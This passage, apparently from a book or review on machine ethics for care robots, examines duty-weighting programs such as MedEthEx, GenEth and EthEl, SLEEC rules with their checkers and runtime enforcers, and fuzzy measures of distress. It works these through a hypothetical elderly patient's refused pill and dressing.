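A simpler program would give each duty a weight, multiply and add up. Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights cannot express the relationships between the duties, and a little algebra on their four cases confirms it. Call the weights *n* for non-maleficence, *b* for beneficence and *a* for autonomy. For the weighted sum to favour the right action each time, all of these must hold:

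- antibiotic: 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*
- chemotherapy: *n* + *b* > *a*
- virus: *a* > *b*
- surgery: 2*b* > *a*

The chemotherapy case makes 4*n* + 4*b* greater than 4*a*, so the antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*. This is possible only if *a* is negative. But the virus and surgery cases together require 2*a* to be greater than *a*, so *a* must also be positive, and no set of weights can satisfy all four cases.

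The scale is part of the problem, because a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than a doubtful one, yet the ethicists treat the two very differently. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 instead of 2, weights of 4, 2 and 3 would reproduce the learned rule's answers in all 18 cases. Weights could therefore capture these verdicts too. The main advantage of clauses is that a nurse can read them and a programmer can trace each one back to the case that produced it.

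Other designers have kept the weights. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a medical adviser built as a network of nodes. A node for autonomy might pass its value to a node for following the patient's preference, and the values circulate until they settle into a recommendation. The developers set the weights on the connections with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random guesses and repeatedly refines the ones that best reproduce the verdicts in the example cases. The network can also capture verdicts that a simple sum cannot, but a patient who asked why the system had overruled her would get a less readable answer.

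### The refused pill, in numbers

The Andersons' next program, EthEl, was a prototype for elder care that decided when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to report a refusal to an overseer, such as a doctor or nurse. It reused MedEthEx's principle, but notified the overseer where MedEthEx would try again.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim list scores for a mild version of the case, in which the medicine would make the patient a little more comfortable and missing it would do no harm.

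| Action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Don't notify minus notify | 0 | −2 | 4 |

Not notifying scores 2 lower on beneficence than notifying and 4 higher on autonomy. The autonomy gain satisfies the clause that requires at least 3, so the robot should not report the refusal. The difference for notifying over not notifying is (0, 2, −4), which satisfies none of the clauses.

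The answer can change if missing the medicine is harmful, and it can also change during the day. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a later robot prototype in which an overseer entered the time to take the medicine, the most harm that missing it could do, the hours until that harm would occur, the most good the medicine could do, and the hours until that good would be lost. The system used these entries to calculate how the scores should rise or fall over time.

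Suppose Mrs Brandt's pill is due at 8 a.m., and her doctor enters a maximum harm of 2 after eight hours. If the harm rises evenly and the robot counts in whole points, it reaches 1 at noon. Notifying then scores +1 on non-maleficence and not notifying scores −1, a difference of 2. With autonomy scored as in MedEthEx, the robot should notify the nurse at noon if the refusal is not fully autonomous, and otherwise say nothing all day. The decision therefore depends on the quality of her reasons, which none of the overseer's five entries describes.

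Notifying is also an odd substitute for trying again, because the robot tells someone else about the patient, whereas a doctor who raises the subject a second time is still talking to her. Ethicists who approve of trying again may not approve of reporting, so their verdicts about persuasion are weak evidence for a rule about reporting.

### GenEth and the missing level of autonomy

GenEth, the Andersons' general tool for learning principles, builds its list of duties from cases instead of starting with a fixed one. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and says which action is right, and the program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to withdraw a verdict, name a feature that differs between the cases, or use a finer scale.

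This is an advantage for care. Suppose an ethicist accepts one of Mrs Brandt's refusals and challenges another that has the same scores. GenEth would require the ethicist to find the difference, perhaps that she was confused on the second morning, and add it to the description. The program would not detect her confusion by itself, but the conflicting verdicts would at least lead somebody to record it.

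Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the principle that GenEth learned for medication. The robot should prefer notifying if any of these is true:

- notifying is better by at least 1 at minimising harm;
- notifying is better by at least 3 at maximising benefit;
- the difference is at least −1 for harm, −3 for benefit and −1 for autonomy.

The scale for autonomy now runs only from −1 to +1, so in the mild case notifying loses 2 on autonomy instead of 4. It gains nothing on harm and only 2 on benefit, so the robot still does not report the refusal. But the shorter scale has no separate level for a fully autonomous refusal, and the first clause ignores autonomy. Under this principle, the robot would report the religious patient whom MedEthEx would leave alone.

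The difference may be defensible. A nurse who learns of a refusal can still respect it, and most people would want somebody to know that a patient is about to die. But the difference matters to a patient who wants to keep the refusal private. If an ethicist thought the verdict wrong, GenEth could widen the scale, but only after somebody entered the case as a new example.

### Sorting the actions of a Nao robot

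The Andersons put the method into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions. A later version had to decide what to do throughout the day, including when to charge its battery. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) lists ten things the robot can detect, among them a low battery, a refused medicine, an ignored warning and a patient who has not moved for a long time. From these, the robot fills in a table with a row for each of six actions and a column for each of seven duties.

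| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The other three duties are to minimise harm, to avoid leaving the patient without interaction and to prevent immobility. Every action scores 0 on them in this example. The robot uses a learned principle to compare the actions in pairs, then sorts them from best to worst, here with reminding first.

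Some of the order follows from the scores alone. Warning and notifying score the same on every duty except autonomy, where notifying is worse, so the robot should warn the patient before reporting her. Charging is at least as good as warning on every duty and better on two. But the duties conflict among the top three actions. Reminding keeps a commitment, charging keeps the robot ready, and seeking a task does some good. Each action's scores add up to −1, so the totals are tied and the robot needs the principle to choose.

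When circumstances change, the robot fills in the table again and re-sorts. Anderson and Anderson (2015) imagine how this would look in a care home. EthEl, now a robot, reminds a resident to take his medicine, but he is busy talking and puts it off. EthEl accepts the delay because the medicine only makes him more comfortable, and it fetches a book for someone. Later, a doctor's instructions indicate that the resident will soon be in pain without the medicine, so EthEl reminds him again and explains the problem. When he doesn't answer, it tells a nurse, then returns to its corner to charge.

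This story is invented, but Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* that they built the system both in simulation and on a real robot. The system comes close to Moor's explicit ethical agent because it represents several duties and compares them. It also does more than rule out bad actions, since a duty can require it to cross the room to help somebody.

Of the duties in these programs, the duty to prevent immobility comes closest to addressing over-assistance. A designer could add a duty to preserve skill in the same way and give fastening Mrs Brandt's buttons for her a score of −1 on it. GenEth would then need ethicists' verdicts on when a person who is cold and tired should still button her own shirt.

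### The Ethical Turing Test

The computer scientist Alan Turing proposed using a machine's answers, rather than a definition of intelligence, to judge whether it is intelligent. The Andersons adapted this idea in their Ethical Turing Test, which a machine passes if enough of its verdicts match those that ethicists give on the same dilemmas.

Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and cars that take over from their drivers. The ethicists' answers agreed with GenEth's principles in 123 of 140 cases, about 88%. All five ethicists agreed with GenEth on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11.

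About 60% of the questions were training cases, which the principles fit by design. One of the ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21, a total of 95 out of 112, or about 85%. So outside ethicists mostly accepted the verdicts, including those on which the system had trained. This is useful evidence that the project's ethicist did not hold unusual views, but weaker evidence of how well the principles handle new cases.

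Ethicists disagreed most often about whether to press a patient who refuses treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to expect a machine to work in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer on medication reminders. This is partly reassuring, but a reminder raises the same problem as soon as the patient says no. EthEl's principle for reporting refusals came from the dilemma about patients who refuse treatment.

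They also expect that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features would raise the score. It probably would, but the test would then leave out much of what makes the decision hard. The ethicists judged written descriptions, while a robot helping Mrs Brandt in her bedroom in the morning would have to identify those features itself, and it could apply an excellent principle to the wrong scores.

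### What ethicists' agreement is worth

Hooker and Kim accept that a machine should follow principles, but object to learning them from intuitions. They write that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found that irrelevant details of a situation can change people's moral intuitions. They add that professional ethicists do no better than other people. The review they cite for this examines whether ethicists' behaviour matches their beliefs, not whether their intuitions are reliable, so it offers little support, as they partly concede in a footnote.

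The Andersons argue in defence that ethicists agree more than their published disputes suggest, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Where ethicists do disagree, the Andersons think machines should not make the decision. This is a sensible limit on which robots to build. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may find itself in a disputed situation anyway, and that not choosing is itself a choice. If ethicists cannot agree whether to report Mrs Brandt's refusal, a robot that does nothing has kept it secret. Someone still has to decide, though the robot's designers can hand the decision to a person in advance, for instance by asking Mrs Brandt in January what the robot should do.

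Hooker and Kim also argue that the Andersons' scores cannot protect one person when harming her benefits many others. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to please ten thousand shareholders. To outweigh a benefit of 10,000, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001, whereas with one shareholder −2 would be enough. The objection works against a weighted sum but less well against MedEthEx, which caps every score at 2 and has a clause that lets autonomy override the other duties whatever their scores. The cap has a drawback, because a benefit to ten thousand people may get the same score as a large benefit to one.

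*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* goes further and argues that a properly programmed agent may eventually have only one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means to bring about enough of it rather than the most possible. A robot with a single duty has no conflicts of duty to resolve. But a refusal would presumably count only through its effect on welfare, which raises the same problem as Cloos's household robot.

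### Whether telling the nurse violates anything

Hooker and Kim's most interesting objection is that the table for the refused pill may be wrong. It scores notifying at −2 on autonomy, and they can find no justification for that score beyond expert opinion. They define autonomy through plans of action that include the reasons for acting as conditions, and say that one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with such a plan.

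Their example is a pedestrian who plans to cross the road if no cars are coming. Pulling her back from an empty road violates her autonomy, but pulling her out of the path of a car she has not noticed does not, because she never planned to cross in front of a car. This reasoning works rather well for Mrs Brandt's memory loss. If she plans to skip the pill only when she has already taken it, reminding her that she hasn't does not interfere with her plan.

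By the same reasoning, telling the nurse does not in itself interfere with anything the patient plans to do. She may prefer that the nurse not know, but this preference does not count as a plan. Hooker and Kim assume that notifying also produces more benefit, so their approach favours notifying in the same case where the Andersons' approach favours silence.

They then change the example so that a patient who misses her medicine loses some privilege she plans to use. Reporting her would now violate her autonomy unless she had agreed to it. Their rule is:

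*consented to notification* and *has not taken the medicine on time* ⇒ *inform the supervisor*

If the patient has agreed, she knows that the privilege depends on taking the medicine, so any coherent plan to use the privilege already includes that condition. A rule that every missed dose be reported, regardless of consent, would interfere with the plans of patients who have not agreed. For consent to be real, staff should talk the matter through with the patient instead of handing her a pile of forms, and she must have realistic alternatives to agreeing.

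The consent rule is better than the definition behind it. Hooker and Kim don't explain what counts as "interference", although their disagreement with the Andersons depends on it. Someone who plans to manage her own medicines without involving the nurse could fairly say that a report interferes with that plan. Keeping a refusal private can matter even when nothing follows from the report, and Sorell and Draper take this seriously in proposing to alert the user instead of a carer. The consent rule avoids much of the dispute because it requires asking the patient beforehand, but it leaves open what the robot should do if Mrs Brandt later objects or no longer remembers consenting.

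### Restricting a choice now for the sake of later ones

The Andersons score a second attempt at persuasion only as a loss of autonomy. Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn developed a related system for moral reasoning in health care. In an extension of that system, restricting someone's autonomy now may increase it later. For example, if a carer presses someone to do tedious exercises today, that person may be able to go out alone next month.

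This makes the duty of autonomy much more useful for deciding how much to help. Suppose Mrs Brandt asks the robot to fasten her buttons, and it encourages her to try one first. Scoring like MedEthEx's would count only that the robot didn't do what she wanted, say as −1. The extended view could also count the later mornings when she can dress without waiting for anyone, say as +2. Autonomy, as well as health, would then be a reason for the robot to hold back.

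But the later gain is uncertain. If practice has a 40% chance of saving the skill, the expected gain is 0.8, which is less than the 1 she loses now. At 60% it is 1.2, so by the same reasoning the robot should refuse her. The argument is also dangerous because it could justify almost any interference on the grounds that it might eventually increase someone's autonomy. It is safest when the person shares the aim and can stop the interference. Otherwise the robot is being paternalistic in Ghosh and colleagues' sense, even if it aims to increase the person's autonomy.

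### Who fills in the table at home

MedEthEx got its scores by asking a health worker questions about the case. Anderson and colleagues said they started with an adviser instead of a robot partly because a person can supply the information and then decide whether to take the advice. A robot alone with Mrs Brandt has to get its scores from sensors, from her, or from information someone entered earlier.

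Small changes in those scores can reverse the robot's decision. Under GenEth's medication principle, if the benefit is 1 and there is no harm, the robot does not tell the nurse about the pill. If the benefit is 2, notifying gains 4 on benefit, which exceeds the bound of 3, so the robot tells the nurse. A harm of 1 would have the same effect. An anxious relative and an easy-going one could therefore get opposite behaviour from the same robot under the same ethicist-approved principle.

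Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, used interviews and discussions from a European project on companion robots to examine tensions between older people, the friends or relatives who look after them, and professional carers. One tension is over using the robot to monitor the older person. The overseer in the Andersons' design is on one side of it, because the overseer both sets the level of harm at which the robot reports a refusal and receives the report.

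Splitting the job would be fairer. A doctor or pharmacist can estimate what missing a dose would do, and should enter those scores. Judging whether Mrs Brandt understands her refusal today takes a conversation with her, and the robot should pass the question to a person if it cannot tell. She should be the one to say how much she minds the nurse knowing, but none of the overseer's five entries can record her answer.

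## Written rules with exceptions, checked in advance and enforced on the robot

A written rule could record Mrs Brandt's answer directly. If she says in January that the nurse needn't hear about a missed vitamin tablet, a designer can make that an exception to the robot's reporting rule, and the robot won't report a missed tablet however useful the vitamin is. A rule can also forbid the robot to touch her shirt once she has told it to stop. This gives her a veto, which no finite penalty could do.

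*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for writing such rules with users, carers, lawyers and ethicists. They are called SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they are meant to cover. Each has the form "when X then do Y, unless Z".

### How each "unless" overrides the last

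Their example is a robot that helps someone dress at home. The first draft of one rule requires the robot to open the curtains whenever the user tells it to. This respects her autonomy, but she may be half dressed, so the writers add an exception to protect her privacy. A second exception covers a user who is highly distressed. The finished rule amounts to this:

- When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,
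- unless she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and tells her why,
- unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated the rule into logic so that a computer can apply it. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. The robot's possible duties are to open the curtains (*o*), not to open them (*n*) and to say why (*s*). The rule then has three parts:

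- *a* ∧ *d* → *o*
- *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*
- *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*

If she is dressed, her distress makes no difference. If she is undressed, it decides the matter.

The translation depends on what "unless" means. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that Ana stays away when she is in Rome, but doesn't strictly imply it, because she might join remotely. Troquard and colleagues therefore read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", and use "in which case" to introduce what happens when B is true. If "unless" also meant "if B, then not A", the first exception would forbid opening the curtains for any undressed user, and the second would contradict it.

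In their translation, an exception counts only if the conditions of all the earlier ones are also true. This makes no difference to the curtains, but it could matter a great deal for Mrs Brandt's pill. Suppose her robot has this rule:

- When she refuses the pill, the robot accepts her refusal and tells nobody,
- unless she believes she has already taken it, in which case the robot tells her it is still in the box,
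- unless missing it would be dangerous, in which case the robot tells the nurse.

On Troquard and colleagues' reading, the robot tells the nurse about a dangerous refusal only if Mrs Brandt is also mistaken about having taken the pill. If she knowingly refuses a heart drug, the robot keeps it private. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the rule language differently. Any exception whose condition is true replaces the default, and if several are true, the robot follows the outermost one. It would therefore report the knowing refusal too.

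Both policies are defensible, but a nurse and a programmer could approve the same three lines while expecting different behavior from the robot. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) recommend replacing "unless" with explicit if-then-else statements. These are less pleasant to read, but they would force whoever writes the pill rule to choose between the two policies.

### From a principle to a rule

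Calinescu and colleagues propose a process with five stages: list what the robot can do, write its rules, check them for flaws, build them into the robot, and verify that the design obeys them. They illustrate it with ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its developers worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two tasks for the robot, which are helping the user cook a simple pasta dish and calling for help after a fall or a fire.

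The list of capabilities comes first because each one can create a moral problem or be needed to solve one. A camera that detects falls also films the user and her visitors. A robot that can tell when someone is unwell should have a way to call for help.

In the second stage, people turn principles into rules. "Respect autonomy" is too abstract for a robot to follow, so the writers choose a proxy, something the robot can check that stands in for the principle. For autonomy they use assent, which the robot can detect through voice recognition. ALMI's sample rules are:

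- At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless she is occupied, in which case remind her later.
- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Townsend and colleagues' method also allows rules against over-assistance. One of their examples of treating people with dignity is letting them do things they have said they prefer to do themselves, such as making tea. A similar rule could require the robot to let Mrs Brandt do her own buttons.

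### Four kinds of flaw

The people who write the rules have different concerns, and a rule that looks sensible by itself may not work with the other rules. Computer scientists have built checkers that search for such problems before anyone builds the robot. The examples in the table are invented.

| Flaw | What the checker finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot cannot obey all the rules | "If she refuses the pill, tell the nurse within 10 minutes" and "If she refuses the pill, tell nobody for an hour" |
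| Redundancy | A robot that obeys the other rules always obeys this one too | "Tell the nurse within an hour", when another rule already requires it within 10 minutes |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something on a list of harms | No rule stops the robot from hiding the pill in her food |
| Over-restrictiveness | The robot cannot achieve its purpose without breaking a rule | A dressing robot may not touch anyone who is undressed |

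The conflict in the table arises every time she refuses. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes one of the checkers, calls this a vacuous conflict. A situational conflict arises only in certain circumstances, so people are more likely to miss it. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends fixing both kinds of conflict before testing whether the rules are insufficient or over-restrictive, because those tests leave out the situations in which rules conflict.

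Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, tested their checker on nine case studies, including assistive robots. Teams of ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers analysed 233 rules, which contained 62 flaws, about one for every four rules. Flaws are evidently common even when specialists write the rules.

The checker can find a missing rule only if somebody has listed the harm the rule would prevent. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must start dressing a patient within 10 minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. If they are open, the robot could leave the patient undressed all morning without breaking the rule. The checker would report this gap if an expert had listed "patient left undressed" as a harm. Similarly, it would warn about lost skill only if somebody had thought of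 that harm and found a way to express it in events the robot can detect.

### A fall and a smoke alarm

Two of ALMI's rules conflict when someone falls and does not agree to a call, and the smoke alarm then sounds. The smoke rule requires a call that the fall rule forbids. Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules sets the ban at four minutes, but their discussion of the conflict mentions three. The calculation here uses four because that is the figure in the rule.

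Suppose the fall happens at minute 0 and the alarm sounds at minute *t*. The robot must call between minute *t* and minute *t* + 2, but it may not call before minute 4. It cannot obey both rules if *t* + 2 is less than 4, that is, if the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait one minute until the ban ends and still call in time.

| Length of the ban | When the robot cannot obey both rules |
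|---|---|
| 4 minutes | The alarm sounds less than 2 minutes after the fall |
| 3 minutes | The alarm sounds less than 1 minute after the fall |
| 1 minute | Never, if the alarm sounds after the fall |

Calinescu and colleagues describe a conflict whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. This is too broad, because for part of that time the ban only delays the call. Their repair, which shortens the ban to one minute, does work, because even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, the robot can still call between minutes 1 and 2.

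The repair leaves a gap when the alarm comes before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not yet called. Its deadline is 30 seconds after the fall, but the ban lasts for 60. A robot that always calls as soon as it hears an alarm would avoid this, but the rule allows it to wait. A better repair would add another exception that lifts the ban whenever there is a smoke alarm. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm this priority in their description of how the robot would run, but not in their revised rule.

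The fall rule has a second flaw, which they classify as over-restrictiveness. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot is forbidden to call for help. The ban would expire after four minutes, but no rule would then require a call. Their revised rule imposes the ban only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

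The rule still does not distinguish refusing from failing to agree. If Mrs Brandt falls and answers "I was only looking for my slippers", she is responsive but has not agreed to a call, so the robot is forbidden to call during the first minute and is never required to. The ban also stays in place if she changes her mind after 20 seconds. No checker would report either problem unless somebody had described it as a harm.

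### Building the rules in and verifying the design

In the fourth stage, engineers connect each term in the rules to the robot's sensors and actions. The rules then run as guardrails, which are separate software that monitors the robot's decisions and blocks or requires certain actions. Because the guardrails are separate, somebody can change a rule without retraining the whole robot, which is useful in care because a person's wishes and health change.

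In the fifth stage, a verification tool compares a model of the robot's design with the rules and searches for a sequence of events that breaks one. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the engineers accidentally let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The tool finds a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the pasta and two more to call for help, but the rule allows only four minutes in total. From this sequence, the engineers can see what to fix.

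If the developers cannot complete a stage, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues count that as a good outcome, because then nobody deploys a robot that breaks the rules.

### Encourage, ask, call a nurse

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, implemented SLEEC rules on a working robot. They wrote nine rules for a humanoid that helps people with diabetes during exercise and meals at a rehabilitation centre. Their system, SLEEC@run.time, adds a software layer called an enforcer, which checks current conditions against the rules. When a rule applies, the enforcer overrides the robot's plan with what the rule requires.

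One of the rules adjusts help in steps. It applies during training, when the patient is not exercising:

- After a minute's rest, the robot shows the next exercise,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case the robot encourages her,
- unless it has already encouraged her, in which case it asks her on its screen how she wants to continue,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it suspends the session, tells her so and alerts a nurse.

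This resembles graded prompting, but if encouragement fails, the robot asks her what she wants instead of encouraging her more strongly, and she can choose to rest or stop. De Sanctis and colleagues record beside each step which principles it serves and which it sacrifices. Asking her, for example, serves autonomy and dignity but sacrifices some of the benefit of exercise.

The order of the exceptions is less reassuring, because it can let the robot continue the session when a patient is in pain. De Sanctis and colleagues use Troquard and colleagues' reading, in which a later exception applies only if the earlier ones are true. If a patient hurts her knee but completes every repetition, she has not done "fewer repetitions than expected", so the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise. If she stops early because of the pain, the robot encourages her first. De Sanctis and colleagues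 chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary program. Giving pain its own rule would be safer.

Other rules put health ahead of choice. A patient who asks for food outside mealtimes gets an explanation of why she can't eat, unless her glucose is low, in which case she gets a snack. The rule's entry lists the explanation as reducing her dignity and autonomy. Sorell and Draper would probably object that an adult with diabetes should be free to have a biscuit. The entry would show them exactly what to object to, which is harder to find in a robot that has learned its behaviour from examples.

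### What the tests of SLEEC@run.time measured

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts about the rules and revised them after each interview. One expert suggested a rule for patients who complain of tiredness while exercising. In the final version, the robot encourages these patients, or does nothing if they prefer to exercise in silence, but it does not offer them a rest in either case.

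The experts also disagreed about the rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected autonomy, while a third considered it a legal requirement, and De Sanctis and colleagues agreed with the third. All four experts were academics who had published on SLEEC methods. Their approval is good evidence that the rules are clear and well formed, but weak evidence that patients or nurses would accept them.

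The researchers then ran 750 simulated cases with random combinations of conditions, such as a warm room or a sleeping patient. A small wheeled robot stood in for the humanoid. The enforcer, which ran on a separate computer, chose the expected action in all 750 cases. The researchers had worked out the expected actions from the same rules, so the perfect score shows that the software follows the rules, but not whether the rules are good.

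Written rules can be enforced fast enough for help with reminders, meals or shirts. The robot received its instruction after 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds of that, and other processing and communication took most of the rest. In tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It still stayed below 300 milliseconds for many sets of up to about 300 clauses, far more than the 23 that the rehabilitation robot has.

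De Sanctis and colleagues ran a much smaller test on a real humanoid robot, ARI, using only the rule for pauses in training. ARI showed exercises and asked for input at the right points, but the prototype could not yet handle time limits, so it did not enforce the minute's rest. The demonstration shows that the enforcer can control a real robot, but it did not measure whether patients exercised more, felt respected or got the right amount of help.

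De Sanctis and colleagues call the robot's state "ethics-respectful" when no rule is triggered. This definition assumes that the rules are complete, and they acknowledge that gaps could lead to unacceptable behaviour. If a patient starts to cry and no rule mentions crying, the enforcer does not intervene.

### Two related designs

Shim and Arkin put rules into a robot that mediates between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Parkinson's can stiffen the face and make emotions harder to read. The robot uses a health care version of the "ethical governor" that Arkin had earlier designed to screen out forbidden actions by autonomous weapons. According to *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020), the robot estimates how embarrassed the patient is and how much empathy the caregiver shows, and it speaks or gestures when the two don't match. It also steps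 in when either person breaks a rule. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that the patient's safety takes priority over the other obligations.

The evaluation used four videos of acted scenes. Participants thought the robot's intervention was most appropriate when it made sure the patient followed safety requirements. But the robot always addressed the patient, even though the problem could be a caregiver's lack of empathy. Participants would have preferred a subtle signal that let the caregiver correct the problem. The rules assumed that the patient was the one who needed correcting, and a consistency check would not have found that assumption.

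Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, added written rules to a simulator like the one in Winfield's robot. Their ethical layer can propose plans as well as veto bad ones, so the robot can act when doing nothing would let someone come to harm. The layer also keeps a log so that investigators can find out why the robot acted as it did. The log would be valuable in a home, where the only witness may have memory loss.

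The researchers used Asimov's laws as the rules because they are simple and well known, not because they thought them adequate. They tested the design on real robots and verified that its decision-making part obeys the laws. Bremner and colleagues caution that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but a proof can show that it chooses correctly given what it believes. If Mrs Brandt's robot wrongly believes that she has taken her pill, it can follow every rule and still fail to remind her.

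### Who decides that she is "highly distressed"

A checker treats "assents", "undressed" and "highly distressed" as either true or false. It can work out what the robot must do for every combination of these values, but not whether the robot has assigned them correctly. A care robot has trouble determining whether the words in even a single rule apply, and philosophers also dispute whether any finite list of rules can capture right action.

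Mrs Brandt may say "Oh, if you must" when the robot offers to call for help. A carer who knows her could probably tell whether she is agreeing, giving in or being polite. The robot has to turn the answer into a yes or a no before it can apply the rule. Townsend and colleagues accept that applying a principle always involves judgement. They want people to exercise that judgement while writing the rules, and do not expect to build empathy into the robot. But the people who wrote the rule about assent cannot hear her tone of voice when she answers.

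Assadi and Inverardi try to solve this problem with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A user can be dressed to some degree between 0 and 1. In their example, she gives each kind of clothing a score and sets a threshold of 0.8 for being dressed. A top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, nightwear 0.8, a dress 1, and a hat or socks 0.1. The robot adds the scores, so a top and trousers make 0.9, which counts as dressed. One advantage is that the user decides what "dressed" means, so someone who doesn't mind the neighbours seeing her in a nightgown can say so.

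But it fails in this case. If Mrs Brandt is wearing trousers and an open shirt that she is still struggling to button, she also scores 0.9, so the robot would class her as dressed and open the curtains. She could add a separate score for an unbuttoned shirt, but only if she thought of it beforehand.

The printed procedure for adding the scores also contains an error, because it makes only one pass per garment. If she is wearing a top and trousers, the first pass counts the trousers and the second only removes them from the list. The procedure then stops before it reaches the top and classes her as undressed. If she puts on socks, it makes a third pass, counts the top and classes her as dressed. A programmer could easily fix this, but the error suggests that the method needs testing on ordinary outfits.

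Distress is harder. Assadi and Inverardi estimate it from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. They class each reading as low, medium or high to some degree and use a set of rules to convert each combination into low, medium or high distress, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The final score is an average of these values, weighted by how well the readings fit each rule:

*D*\* = Σ(*D*<sub>i</sub> × *w*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>

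*D*<sub>i</sub> is the distress value that rule *i* gives, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is how well the readings fit that rule. If the user is undressed, the robot opens the curtains when *D*\* is above 0.6.

The heart-rate ranges are an odd choice for this purpose. For a 40-year-old, a medium rate is 90 to 153 beats per minute and a high rate is above 180. A common rule of thumb puts maximum heart rate at 220 minus age, which is 180 at 40. The medium range is 50% to 85% of that maximum, which people often aim for during exercise. Someone sobbing in a chair with a pulse of 120 would therefore have only a medium rate. Vital signs also change for reasons other than emotion. A fever raises temperature and pulse even in someone who is content, and beta blockers, which many older people take, slow the heart even when someone is frightened.

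In the paper's worked example, the score is 0.635, and the robot opens the curtains. Assadi and Inverardi omit the arithmetic and do not list which combinations of readings count as high distress, so nobody can recalculate the score from the user's vital signs. It is possible, however, to work out what the score means. They place it where medium and high distress overlap and interpret it as high. If only the medium and high rules contributed, and *x* is the share of the weight on the high ones, then:

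0.5 × (1 − *x*) + 0.8 × *x* = 0.635, so *x* = 0.45

The medium rules therefore had 55% of the weight, so by the paper's formula the user was closer to medium distress than to high. An even split between medium and high would give 0.65. If the threshold had been 0.65 instead of 0.6, the robot would have kept the curtains closed.

Fuzzy logic lets the robot represent distress as a matter of degree, but the curtains still have to open or stay closed, so somebody has to set a threshold. Here the threshold comes from the shape of a graph, and moving it by 0.05 changes whether an undressed woman is visible from the street. Before measuring her pulse, the robot could tell her that she isn't dressed yet and ask whether she still wants the curtains open.

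## Using language models to judge what a robot should do

A robot can also use a language model to judge from Mrs Brandt's words whether she is "highly distressed". If she is undressed and sobs "Open them, I can't breathe in here", Assadi and Inverardi's method would still rely on her pulse and temperature. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and in the process they learn a lot about how people talk about fear, modesty and refusal. A vision-language model also accepts images, so a robot can send it a picture of the room along with her request.

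### How a model enters the decision

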